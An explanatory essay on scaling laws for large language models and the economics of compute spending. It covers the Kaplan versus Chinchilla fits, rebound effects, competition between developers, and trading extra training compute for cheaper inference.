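# How economics drives efficiency gains in AI training and inference when scaling has diminishing returns

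## Scaling laws and the costs of building and running a model

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, improve when developers use more computing power to build them. The improvement is regular enough to forecast, but each equal step takes many times as much computing power as the one before. Meanwhile, developers have found ways to get the same result with far less computation. How much each trend matters depends on the costs of building and running a model.

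### Training, inference and who pays

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. The collection of web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averaged 1.4 tokens per word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that a large model has billions of. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Inference means running the trained model to produce text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training or inference takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

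As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token. In training it needs about 6N, because working out how to adjust the parameters adds roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, and each token in use takes about 1.4 × 10^11.

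The developer pays for training once, before the model has earned anything, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Whoever runs the machines pays for inference and usually recovers the cost by charging customers per token or by subscription. If the developer publishes the parameters, another company may run the model. By the rules of thumb, Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before inference had used as much compute as training. Developers also pay for experiments, the many trial runs that come before a full-sized one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiments as a separate quantity from training compute for this reason.

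A model is first pretrained on a huge, unsorted body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, reports that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, but that the later stages can now also use a significant amount.

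Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative of its natural logarithm; the loss is the average. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, and a perfect predictor would reach zero. No predictor can get there, since nobody could know for certain how a stranger's sentence will begin. The measure ignores reinforcement learning entirely. It is still useful to developers because, as Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. (This is the Kaplan of the 2020 paper, now at Anthropic.)

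### The power law

In its simple form the scaling law reads

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks.

With b = 0.15, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss. Doubling it again removes about 10% of what remains, so the loss falls by less, even though the second doubling adds twice as many operations as the first. Kaplan's group concluded from their own curves in 2020 that returns diminish, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still puts the effect of doubling a model's size or its data at only a few percent of the loss.

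Under this formula, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/b) to halve the reducible loss. That is a factor of about a million if b is 0.05 and about a hundred if b is 0.15. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about ten years and a hundredfold increase a little over three.

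### Kaplan, Chinchilla and why they disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers (the network design behind nearly all language models) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. On logarithmic axes the loss fell along straight lines, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. When they allocated compute in the best way they could find, the exponent was 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. This figure applies to the whole loss, including any part that no model could remove, because their formula had no minimum above zero. They knew that the lines had to bend eventually, because language is not fully predictable. They guessed that this would happen at or before a loss of about 1.7 and a size of about a trillion parameters, though they allowed for a tenfold error in either direction.

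"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, fitted this pattern, as each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and arrived at a different rule. In one of their three methods they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to do well however much text it sees, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough. The best size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so a model twice as large should train on twice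 as much text. Another of the methods fitted all the results with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the lowest achievable loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on finite data. Because compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows that, at the best split, N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β) and D as compute to the power α/(α+β). Both terms then fall at the same rate as compute grows, which recovers the simple law with b = αβ/(α+β).

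Chinchilla, the test of the new rule, used the same compute budget as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training data. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's group because the latter had not fitted the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time, to the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found that this mattered little. Over more than 900 training runs, they reproduced the older result and then corrected its flaws one at a time. In their initial reproduction, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84. Kaplan's group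 had left out the compute of the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model, and counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening a warm-up period that was too long for small models lowered it to 0.60. Fitting the schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size, without such a schedule, gave 0.50, which matches Chinchilla's value.

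Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer mostly by calculation. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes that Kaplan's group had used, and counted parameters as that group had. This reproduced the older rule for model size almost exactly. When they also fitted the simulated losses without a floor, the compute exponent came out at 0.066 to 0.069, whereas Chinchilla's formula implies 0.155 to 0.178. Most of the gap between the two exponents in the worked example therefore comes from small models, a different way of counting parameters, and a missing floor, so the exponents are hardly rival forecasts of the same quantity.

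Chinchilla's constants needed correcting too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the published formula did not fit them. The original team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla actually had, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the faulty ones. The estimates still depend on the fitting method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a fit to 217 of the same points, with a slightly different measure of error, in which the data exponent β rises from 0.37 to 0.46.

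| Fit | Floor | Exponent b | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | about 1,000,000× | 10 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | about 88× | 3.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | about 49× | 2.8 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.199 | about 33× | 2.5 |

With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for the Chinchilla model. Of this, 1.82 is a floor that scaling cannot lower, and only 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and would lower the total loss by 4%. Such extrapolations are uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than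 those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### What a lower loss is worth

The value of a 4% lower loss depends on how much more useful it makes the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Small drops in loss have still accompanied very large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, while the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in ability as the loss nears its floor. That may be right, but it is hard to check because nobody knows where the floor is.

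Models can also become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 comparing pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130 and 140, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

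Reinforcement learning accounts for much of this, along with reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning doesn't lower the pretraining loss, and it uses inference compute every time. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use on a task changes how capable the agent appears. Developers can therefore improve capability by adding compute at several stages, and they do shift compute between them. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. The scaling law describes only pretraining compute, and returns to compute at other stages may diminish at different rates.

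### Three routes to lower cost

Costs can fall through cheaper hardware, better training methods or cheaper serving. These lower different costs, though people often call all three "efficiency".

Better hardware reduces the money or electricity needed for each operation, but it does not change how many operations a given training recipe requires. Epoch AI found that the peak operations per watt of AI chips rose about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles the number of operations Nvidia's H100 chip can perform per second.

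Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss or score. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same compute, but in the corrected formula Gopher's reducible loss is 0.18 and Chinchilla's is 0.16. With the best split between model size and training data, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss on the same chips using less than half as many operations.

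Chinchilla is also cheaper to run than Gopher because it has a quarter of the parameters and needs about 140 billion operations per token, compared with Gopher's 560 billion. Savings in training and in serving don't always come together. A developer can make a finished model cheaper to run without changing its training, and some training methods improve a model without making it smaller.

Researchers often combine hardware and training methods into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations. Two years later it trains another with 4 × 10^24, using better methods that reach any given loss with a third of the operations the old ones needed. The new model's effective compute is 12 × 10^24 operations, the number the old methods would have needed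 to match it. With b = 0.15, the reducible loss falls by 31%, compared with 19% from the extra operations alone.

Using a single multiplier is accurate only if a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's saves a larger share as compute budgets grow, because the two rules diverge further. Effective compute also leaves out serving costs, so it can rise a great deal while the model becomes more expensive to use.

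The scaling law includes neither prices nor the value of a lower loss. Epoch AI said that whether the trend continued would depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. So far they have been willing, although the scaling law alone might suggest that they would stop once the next improvement cost too much. Total spending keeps rising as each improvement costs more than the last, even though customers can now get last year's capability for a fraction of last year's price.

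## Theory: how much to spend when each improvement costs more

A developer may find it worthwhile to halve the reducible loss even if doing so takes a hundred times as much compute, depending on the value of the lower loss and the price of compute. A simple economic model of the developer's decision adds these two factors to the scaling law. It also bears on a dispute between investors and AI companies over whether developers end up buying less compute when someone finds a way to train models with less of it.

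### One developer's choice

Suppose a developer buys C operations at a price of p each. If its methods have efficiency K, its effective compute is X = KC, and each unit of X costs p/K. A better training method raises K and a cheaper chip lowers p, so either one reduces this cost. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) combines the two in much the same way, under the name "compute investment efficiency".

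If a model with effective compute X is worth V(X) to the developer, the developer's profit is V(X) − pC. The developer should keep buying compute until one more unit of X adds only as much value as it costs.

Take first a developer for whom value is linear in the loss, so that a reduction of 0.01 is always worth the same amount. Let v be the value of lowering the loss by one. The reducible loss is a × X^(−b), so one more unit of effective compute is worth v × a × b × X^(−b−1). The developer stops where this equals p/K. Multiplying both sides by X turns the right-hand side into total spending, pC:

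spending = b × (v × a × X^(−b))

The bracketed term is the value of removing all the remaining reducible loss. With b = 0.15, the developer spends 15% of that value. When efficiency improves, the developer reaches a lower loss, so removing the rest is worth less and spending falls. Solving for X gives spending proportional to K^(−b/(1+b)). The elasticity of spending, its percentage change for a 1% gain in efficiency, is therefore −b/(1+b), or about −0.13. Doubling K raises effective compute by 83% and cuts spending by about 9%.

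Suppose value is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, V = v × ln X, so that every doubling is worth the same. One more unit is then worth v/X. The developer buys until this equals the unit's price, p/K. Multiplying both sides by X shows that total spending, pX/K, equals v, so it doesn't depend on efficiency, K. If efficiency doubles, the developer spends the same amount and gets twice the effective compute.

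In the third case, value is a power of effective compute, V = v × X^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The same steps give spending = γ × V, so the developer spends a fixed share of V, and V rises with efficiency. The elasticity of spending with respect to K is γ/(1−γ), so doubling K doubles spending when γ is 0.5. This elasticity formula also covers the other two cases, with γ = −b for the linear one and γ = 0 for the logarithm. At γ = 1 or above, there is no best amount to spend, because if the first unit is worth buying, so is every later one. The developer then stops only when it runs out of money or chips.

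| Value to the developer | Spending when efficiency doubles | Value of the next halving of the reducible loss, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in loss (b = 0.15) | falls 9% | half as much |
| Logarithm of effective compute | unchanged | the same |
| Power of effective compute, γ = 0.2 | rises 19% | 2.5 times as much |
| Power of effective compute, γ = 0.5 | doubles | 10 times as much |

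Returns diminish in every row, since each extra operation is worth less than the one before. The same scaling curve can therefore go with falling, constant or rising investment, depending on how much the developer values ability.

Better methods and cheaper chips have the same effect on spending in this model, but different effects on the number of operations. In the linear case, a method that doubles K reduces both spending and operations by 9%. Halving the price of chips also reduces spending by 9%, but the developer buys 83% more operations.

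### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the consumption of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the rise in use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total consumption of the resource. The rebound is large even in the linear case. The developer could have halved its spending and kept the same loss, but it cuts spending by only 9%.

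The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, total spending rises as the price falls. Here the elasticity of demand for effective compute is 1/(1−γ), which is 0.87 in the linear case, exactly 1 for the logarithm, and 2 for γ = 0.5.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) traces the formal theory to energy economics. Harry Saunders worked out the conditions under which efficiency raises an economy's total energy use. Severin Borenstein split the rebound into a substitution effect, in which buyers switch to what has become cheaper, and an income effect, in which they spend the money they save. Both effects can be small, and most of the recent estimates the paper cites for rented cloud machines put the elasticity below one.

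*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for compute from reasoning models has no natural saturation point, because their answers improve with more compute, whereas older computing workloads eventually ran into the limits of a market or of human attention. But demand can be unlimited without being elastic. In the logarithmic case, the developer always wants more effective compute but never raises its budget.

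*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that when tokens get cheaper, companies that build products on top of a model redesign them to use more tokens for each task, with longer reasoning, more context and more calls to other software. Demand for tokens can then rise proportionally more than the price falls. The paper's simulation reproduces this effect, but it rests on the same assumptions as the theory, so it illustrates the effect but adds little evidence for it.

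Epoch AI's early 2025 essay *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* questions the comparison with coal. Most studies of modern energy markets find a rebound in demand too weak to raise total energy use, and AI need not behave like coal or cars. The essay gives two other reasons to expect higher spending. A better method raises the performance that a developer can expect from its largest training run, which makes that run more attractive. Cheaper AI can also replace other inputs, above all human labour. The first reason does not apply to every saving. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, mostly gives more people access to an existing level of ability and does little for the largest runs.

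The second reason could matter a great deal, because wages make up about 60% of US output and computing hardware only about 0.6%. If AI came to do most work, compute spending could in principle grow a hundredfold relative to the economy. Epoch AI also describes a precedent for the opposite outcome. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000 as computing became vastly cheaper, but that share then fell, possibly because consumers had most of the devices they wanted. Epoch AI expects AI spending to fall in the same way if AI stalls at roughly the level of a good chatbot.

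It also points out that spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly, and says this contradicts the idea that efficiency reduces spending. The evidence is weaker than that, because in all three cases above spending also rises with v, the value that the developer places on ability. A company that discovers a large market for its models will spend more even if each gain in efficiency, taken alone, leads it to spend a little less.

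### A model with customers

The three value functions so far are assumptions. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) derives its value function from customers who each need a minimum quality before the model is useful to them. A developer with no competitors chooses the size of the model, the amount of training data, and the number of tokens to sell. Quality rises as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.3. Data must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows as the square of that number, and quality rises only as compute to the power of about 0.15.

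Under the most favourable assumption they consider, the price customers will pay is proportional to quality. A better model then sells at a higher price and in larger volume, so revenue grows roughly as the square of quality, or equivalently as compute to the power 0.3. Ignoring the cost of inference, this is the power case with γ = 0.3. If the price rises only with the logarithm of quality, the best training budget hardly changes with efficiency.

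Hao and Merrill compare their model with three annual trends: training compute grows fivefold, operations per dollar 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of methods threefold. They conclude that spending has grown too fast to maximise profit unless the price is nearly proportional to quality. This comparison is flawed because it applies their theory's limits on spending to growth in operations. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations every year, fivefold growth in operations requires only about 3.65-fold growth in spending.

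Those limits are also very loose, allowing spending to grow 4.1-fold a year in the logarithmic version and 7.6-fold in the most favourable one. But if the threefold gain in methods counts as a threefold saving in compute, the cost of effective compute falls 4.1-fold a year, and a developer with γ = 0.3 would raise its spending only about 1.8-fold. For efficiency alone to produce 3.65-fold growth, γ would have to be about 0.48. Hao and Merrill's doubts about recent spending therefore still apply after the correction, at least for a developer whose market stays the same size. The rest of the growth would have to come from a growing market, competition or hopes for much better models.

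In their model, a shortage of training data reverses the effect of cheaper chips on spending. Once the developer has used all the text available, it has no reason to train a larger model, so it buys the same number of operations as before and pays less for them.

### When two firms want the same prize

Hao and Merrill's developer has no competitors, which is far from the situation of the companies that train the largest models. A simple contest shows what rivalry changes. Two firms compete for a prize worth W, perhaps the customers who always choose the best model. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the two firms' combined effective compute. If both use methods of efficiency K, then firm 1's chance is

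K × C1 / (K × C1 + K × C2) = C1 / (C1 + C2)

K cancels because a method that both firms use gives neither an advantage. Firm 1 keeps buying compute until one more operation adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which happens where W × C2/(C1 + C2)² = p. The firms are alike, so they buy the same amount and each spends W/4. Together they spend half the prize on compute, however efficient their methods are. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) gives (n−1)/n as the share of the prize that n equal firms spend together, which is 80% for five firms.

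Diminishing returns lower this share, but they don't make it depend on efficiency. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula for contests in which the chance of winning depends on a power of what each firm buys. If that power is 0.15, as it would be if customers chose in proportion to the inverse of each model's reducible loss, two firms together spend only 7.5% of the prize. In *Search Contests* (2026), by contrast, players buy as many random draws as they like and the best draw wins. Total spending equals the whole prize, so cheaper draws only lead to more of them. The paper mentions laboratories tuning the design of their models as a similar search, with the important difference that several laboratories can profit at once and a better result earns more.

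Suppose firm 1 finds a method twice as efficient as its rival's and keeps it secret. Each firm then spends 22% of the prize instead of 25%, and firm 1 wins two times in three. Its expected profit rises from 25% of the prize to 44%, while its rival's falls to 11%. If the rival learns the method, each firm's spending and expected profit return to 25%. The firms therefore have a strong motive to look for savings, even though the savings never reduce their spending for long.

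Economists developed models of this kind around 1980 to study patent races, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds its account of AI companies on that work. The weakest assumption of these models here is that the prize is fixed. If better AI models attract new customers, the prize W grows with capability, and a shared gain in efficiency can raise spending after all. Zhang and Zhang add that one firm's progress reduces the value of the models its rivals already have. A firm may therefore have to keep investing just to maintain its position, even if its customers would have been happy with last year's model.

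### Altman and Amodei

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both expect developers to spend efficiency savings on better models. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman argues that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also claims that the value to society of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

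Altman's conclusion depends mostly on the last of these points. If intelligence is ln X and each unit of it is worth the same, this is the logarithmic case, and efficiency gains leave spending unchanged. If value instead grows exponentially with intelligence, it is a power of effective compute, as in the third case. When γ is below 1, steady efficiency gains are then enough to make the best budget grow exponentially, so Altman's conclusion would follow even if value grew only exponentially. Super-exponential growth, taken literally, eventually exceeds every power of X, including those at which a developer should spend all the money it can raise.

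Altman illustrates the value with a million AI software engineers but doesn't try to measure it. Value to society also differs from revenue, since competition may pass most of the benefit on to customers. After a tenfold fall in price, "much more use" raises spending only if use grows more than tenfold. Hao and Merrill note that Altman has a clear agenda as OpenAI's chief executive and that the third claim is not well defined. They still find exponential growth in training budgets consistent with their own model, as long as efficiency keeps improving and data don't run out.

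Dario Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) in response to the release of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its cheaply trained DeepSeek-V3, and to a fall of about 17% in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei found the fall baffling. The essay mainly defends American restrictions on selling chips to China, partly by arguing that efficient methods don't make chips less important.

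In Amodei's example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency halves each of these costs. Amodei writes that companies typically respond by spending "more, not less", because a more intelligent system is so valuable. This is the third case. But he later writes that companies put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend", which is the second case.

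In the example, suppose every further 20 percentage points is worth $100 million to the developer. This is the logarithmic case, so the best budget is about $43 million however efficient the methods are. Doubling efficiency raises the score from about 53% to 59%. Efficiency gains raise the best budget only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei suggests that they may be, since spending ten times more could take a model from an undergraduate's skill to that of someone with a PhD.

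A limit on funding would also reconcile the two statements. Amodei says that only a company's financial resources limit what it spends on smarter models. A company that already spends all the money it can raise won't change its budget when its methods improve, however much it values ability. Its budget grows later, if better models persuade investors to provide more. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described falling costs and rising spending as opposing trends, with spending the stronger. A growing market or growing investor confidence would explain that at least as well as the third case does.

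### The case for convergence

By contrast, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues from the scaling law that diminishing returns will eventually leave the biggest spenders with little advantage over developers on small budgets.

Their model begins with two developers that each spend $1,000 on training, enough for about 10^20 operations. One goes on spending $1,000. The other, the leader, raises its budget 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Both follow the Chinchilla law with an exponent of 0.155 and the same floor. The gap between their losses is then

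A × (3.9^t × C0)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C0)^(−0.155)

where t is the number of years, C0 is the compute they started with, and A is 1,070. The gap widens at first because the leader improves faster. It peaks after about 3.3 years and then narrows, because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the small developer is still making progress. With an exponent close to the one Kaplan's group found in 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years instead.

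| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Years until the small developer matches the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 9.3 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 14 |

The figures in every column come from the formula. By year ten the gap in loss has more than halved from its peak, but the last column shows that the small developer now needs 9.3 years to reach the leader's current level, up from 3.1. The ratio between the two reducible losses has also grown, from about 2 to about 7. Whether the leader's advantage is shrinking depends, as before, on the value function. It shrinks if value is linear in loss. If value follows the logarithm of effective compute, the advantage grows by the same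 amount every year, and if value is a power of effective compute, it grows exponentially.

The assumptions almost guarantee that the two developers' losses converge. Both approach the same floor, so they must end up close together as long as both keep improving, and their rates of progress determine only when this happens. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that the small developer can use every new method as soon as the leader can. If it always had to wait two years, it would fall further behind, and the gap would still close but take longer.

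The authors acknowledge that a small gap in loss may not mean a small gap in ability, but they offer several reasons to think the two gaps grow and shrink together. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they fit an S-shaped curve that links loss to score. Under this curve, the leader's advantage in score grows and shrinks much as the gap in loss does. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

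They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts language better, with a 5% risk of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, so it rises as the gap shrinks. The observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and about 80 after fifteen years, which is still only a short paragraph. A human reader would need more text, but the models are still distinguishable.

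Users who don't train models catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can afford to run on a fixed budget per token grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest fall in prices they found. A model ten times larger is trained with about a hundred times as much compute, so the user can soon afford the best model available. This works only if the leader sells access to its best model or publishes it.

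Their evidence supports this second version better than the first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models at any price. For training budgets, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute, and the performance gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the main objection to their own argument, which is that a tiny difference in average loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. A model that can't do arithmetic assigns the right answer a probability of 10%, and a model that can do arithmetic assigns it 90%. Their average losses differ by only 0.002. Long tasks also magnify small differences. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes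 a hundred steps without error in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%.

Competition can have the same effect. In a game, a trading market or a cyberattack, the stronger system can look for the situations that its opponent handles worst, so its average advantage on ordinary text is a poor predictor of who wins. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model applies to systems that learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. Such systems can acquire skills that they could not learn from any amount of human text, and two developers that train on different tasks no longer converge on the same floor.

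## Theory: paying more in training to pay less in use

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, reached its loss at about the lowest possible training cost. A developer that expects many users can still save money by training a model half that size on more text until it reaches the same loss. The smaller model costs more to train but less to run, so with enough use it is cheaper overall.

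### The cheapest model to own

Suppose a model processes T tokens over its working life, counting both what users send and what it writes back. By the rules of thumb, its lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NT

The number of parameters, N, appears in both terms, while the training data, D, appears only in the first. Making the model smaller therefore saves compute on every token served, while the extra text it needs adds compute only once, during training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the N and D that minimise this sum at a given loss. When a model serves far fewer tokens than it saw in training, the answer is close to Chinchilla's rule. With heavier use, the best model is smaller and trains on more text. For example, a developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17% of lifetime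 compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer.

Under the constants estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's reducible loss is the sum of 0.081 from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the first part to 0.104, so the second has to fall to 0.053 to keep the total the same. That takes about 3.6 trillion training tokens, 2.6 times as many as before. Training compute rises by 30%, from 5.9 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23 operations. In use, the smaller model saves 70 billion operations per token, so it makes up for the extra 1.8 × 10^23 training operations after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

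The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. All five models have Chinchilla's loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (70 billion = 1) | Tokens served to break even with the 70-billion model | Tokens served at which this size is the cheapest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | – | almost none |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion | 2 trillion |
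| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.30 | 2.5 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 2.0 | 6.5 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 | 24 trillion | 360 trillion |

A developer can remove the first 29% of a model's parameters with only 6% more training compute, because model size and data are almost perfect substitutes near the optimum. The extra compute needed rises quickly with further cuts. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would match Chinchilla's loss under the formula, because the loss term for model size alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

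The savings depend on the constants in the scaling law. Sardana and colleagues used the ones that Hoffmann's group had published, before the fitting error came to light. In another of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and will serve 10 trillion tokens. They recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model instead, which saves 28% of lifetime compute. With the corrected constants, the 30-billion-parameter model needs much less training text, so serving makes up more of its lifetime compute. The best replacement then has about 12 billion parameters and saves about 41%.

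### Does a small model keep learning?

Hoffmann's group had mostly trained models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so the lower rows of the table go beyond their evidence. To test this range, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling up to the highest ratio, and scores on a broad set of tests rose as it fell. But the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary runs would predict.

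The break-even point depends heavily on the formula's constants. With those that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs, the 35-billion-parameter model needs about 6 trillion training tokens, takes more than twice as much compute to train as the 70-billion one, and breaks even only after serving about 10 trillion tokens. This is also an extrapolation, because their largest model had 6 billion parameters. I trust the direction of the result much more than the 2.5 trillion figure. A better formula may narrow the range. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting one set of runs that used more data than the runs used for fitting.

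Sardana and colleagues also take the steady fall in loss as evidence that there is no critical size below which a model could never match a larger one. That doesn't quite follow, because in the Chinchilla formula the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model keeps falling as the model is trained on more text but never gets as low as Chinchilla's.

### Guessing the demand

The developer has to choose the model's size before it knows how many people will use it. If it trains the 35-billion-parameter model and nobody uses it, it has wasted extra compute equal to 30% of what training the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken. If it trains the 70-billion-parameter model and serves 9 trillion tokens, its lifetime compute is about a third higher than with the smaller model, and the excess approaches 100% as use grows. A developer that is unsure about demand therefore has some reason to err on the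 side of the smaller model. But if a better model will replace it within months, there is little time for the savings in use to offset the extra training compute.

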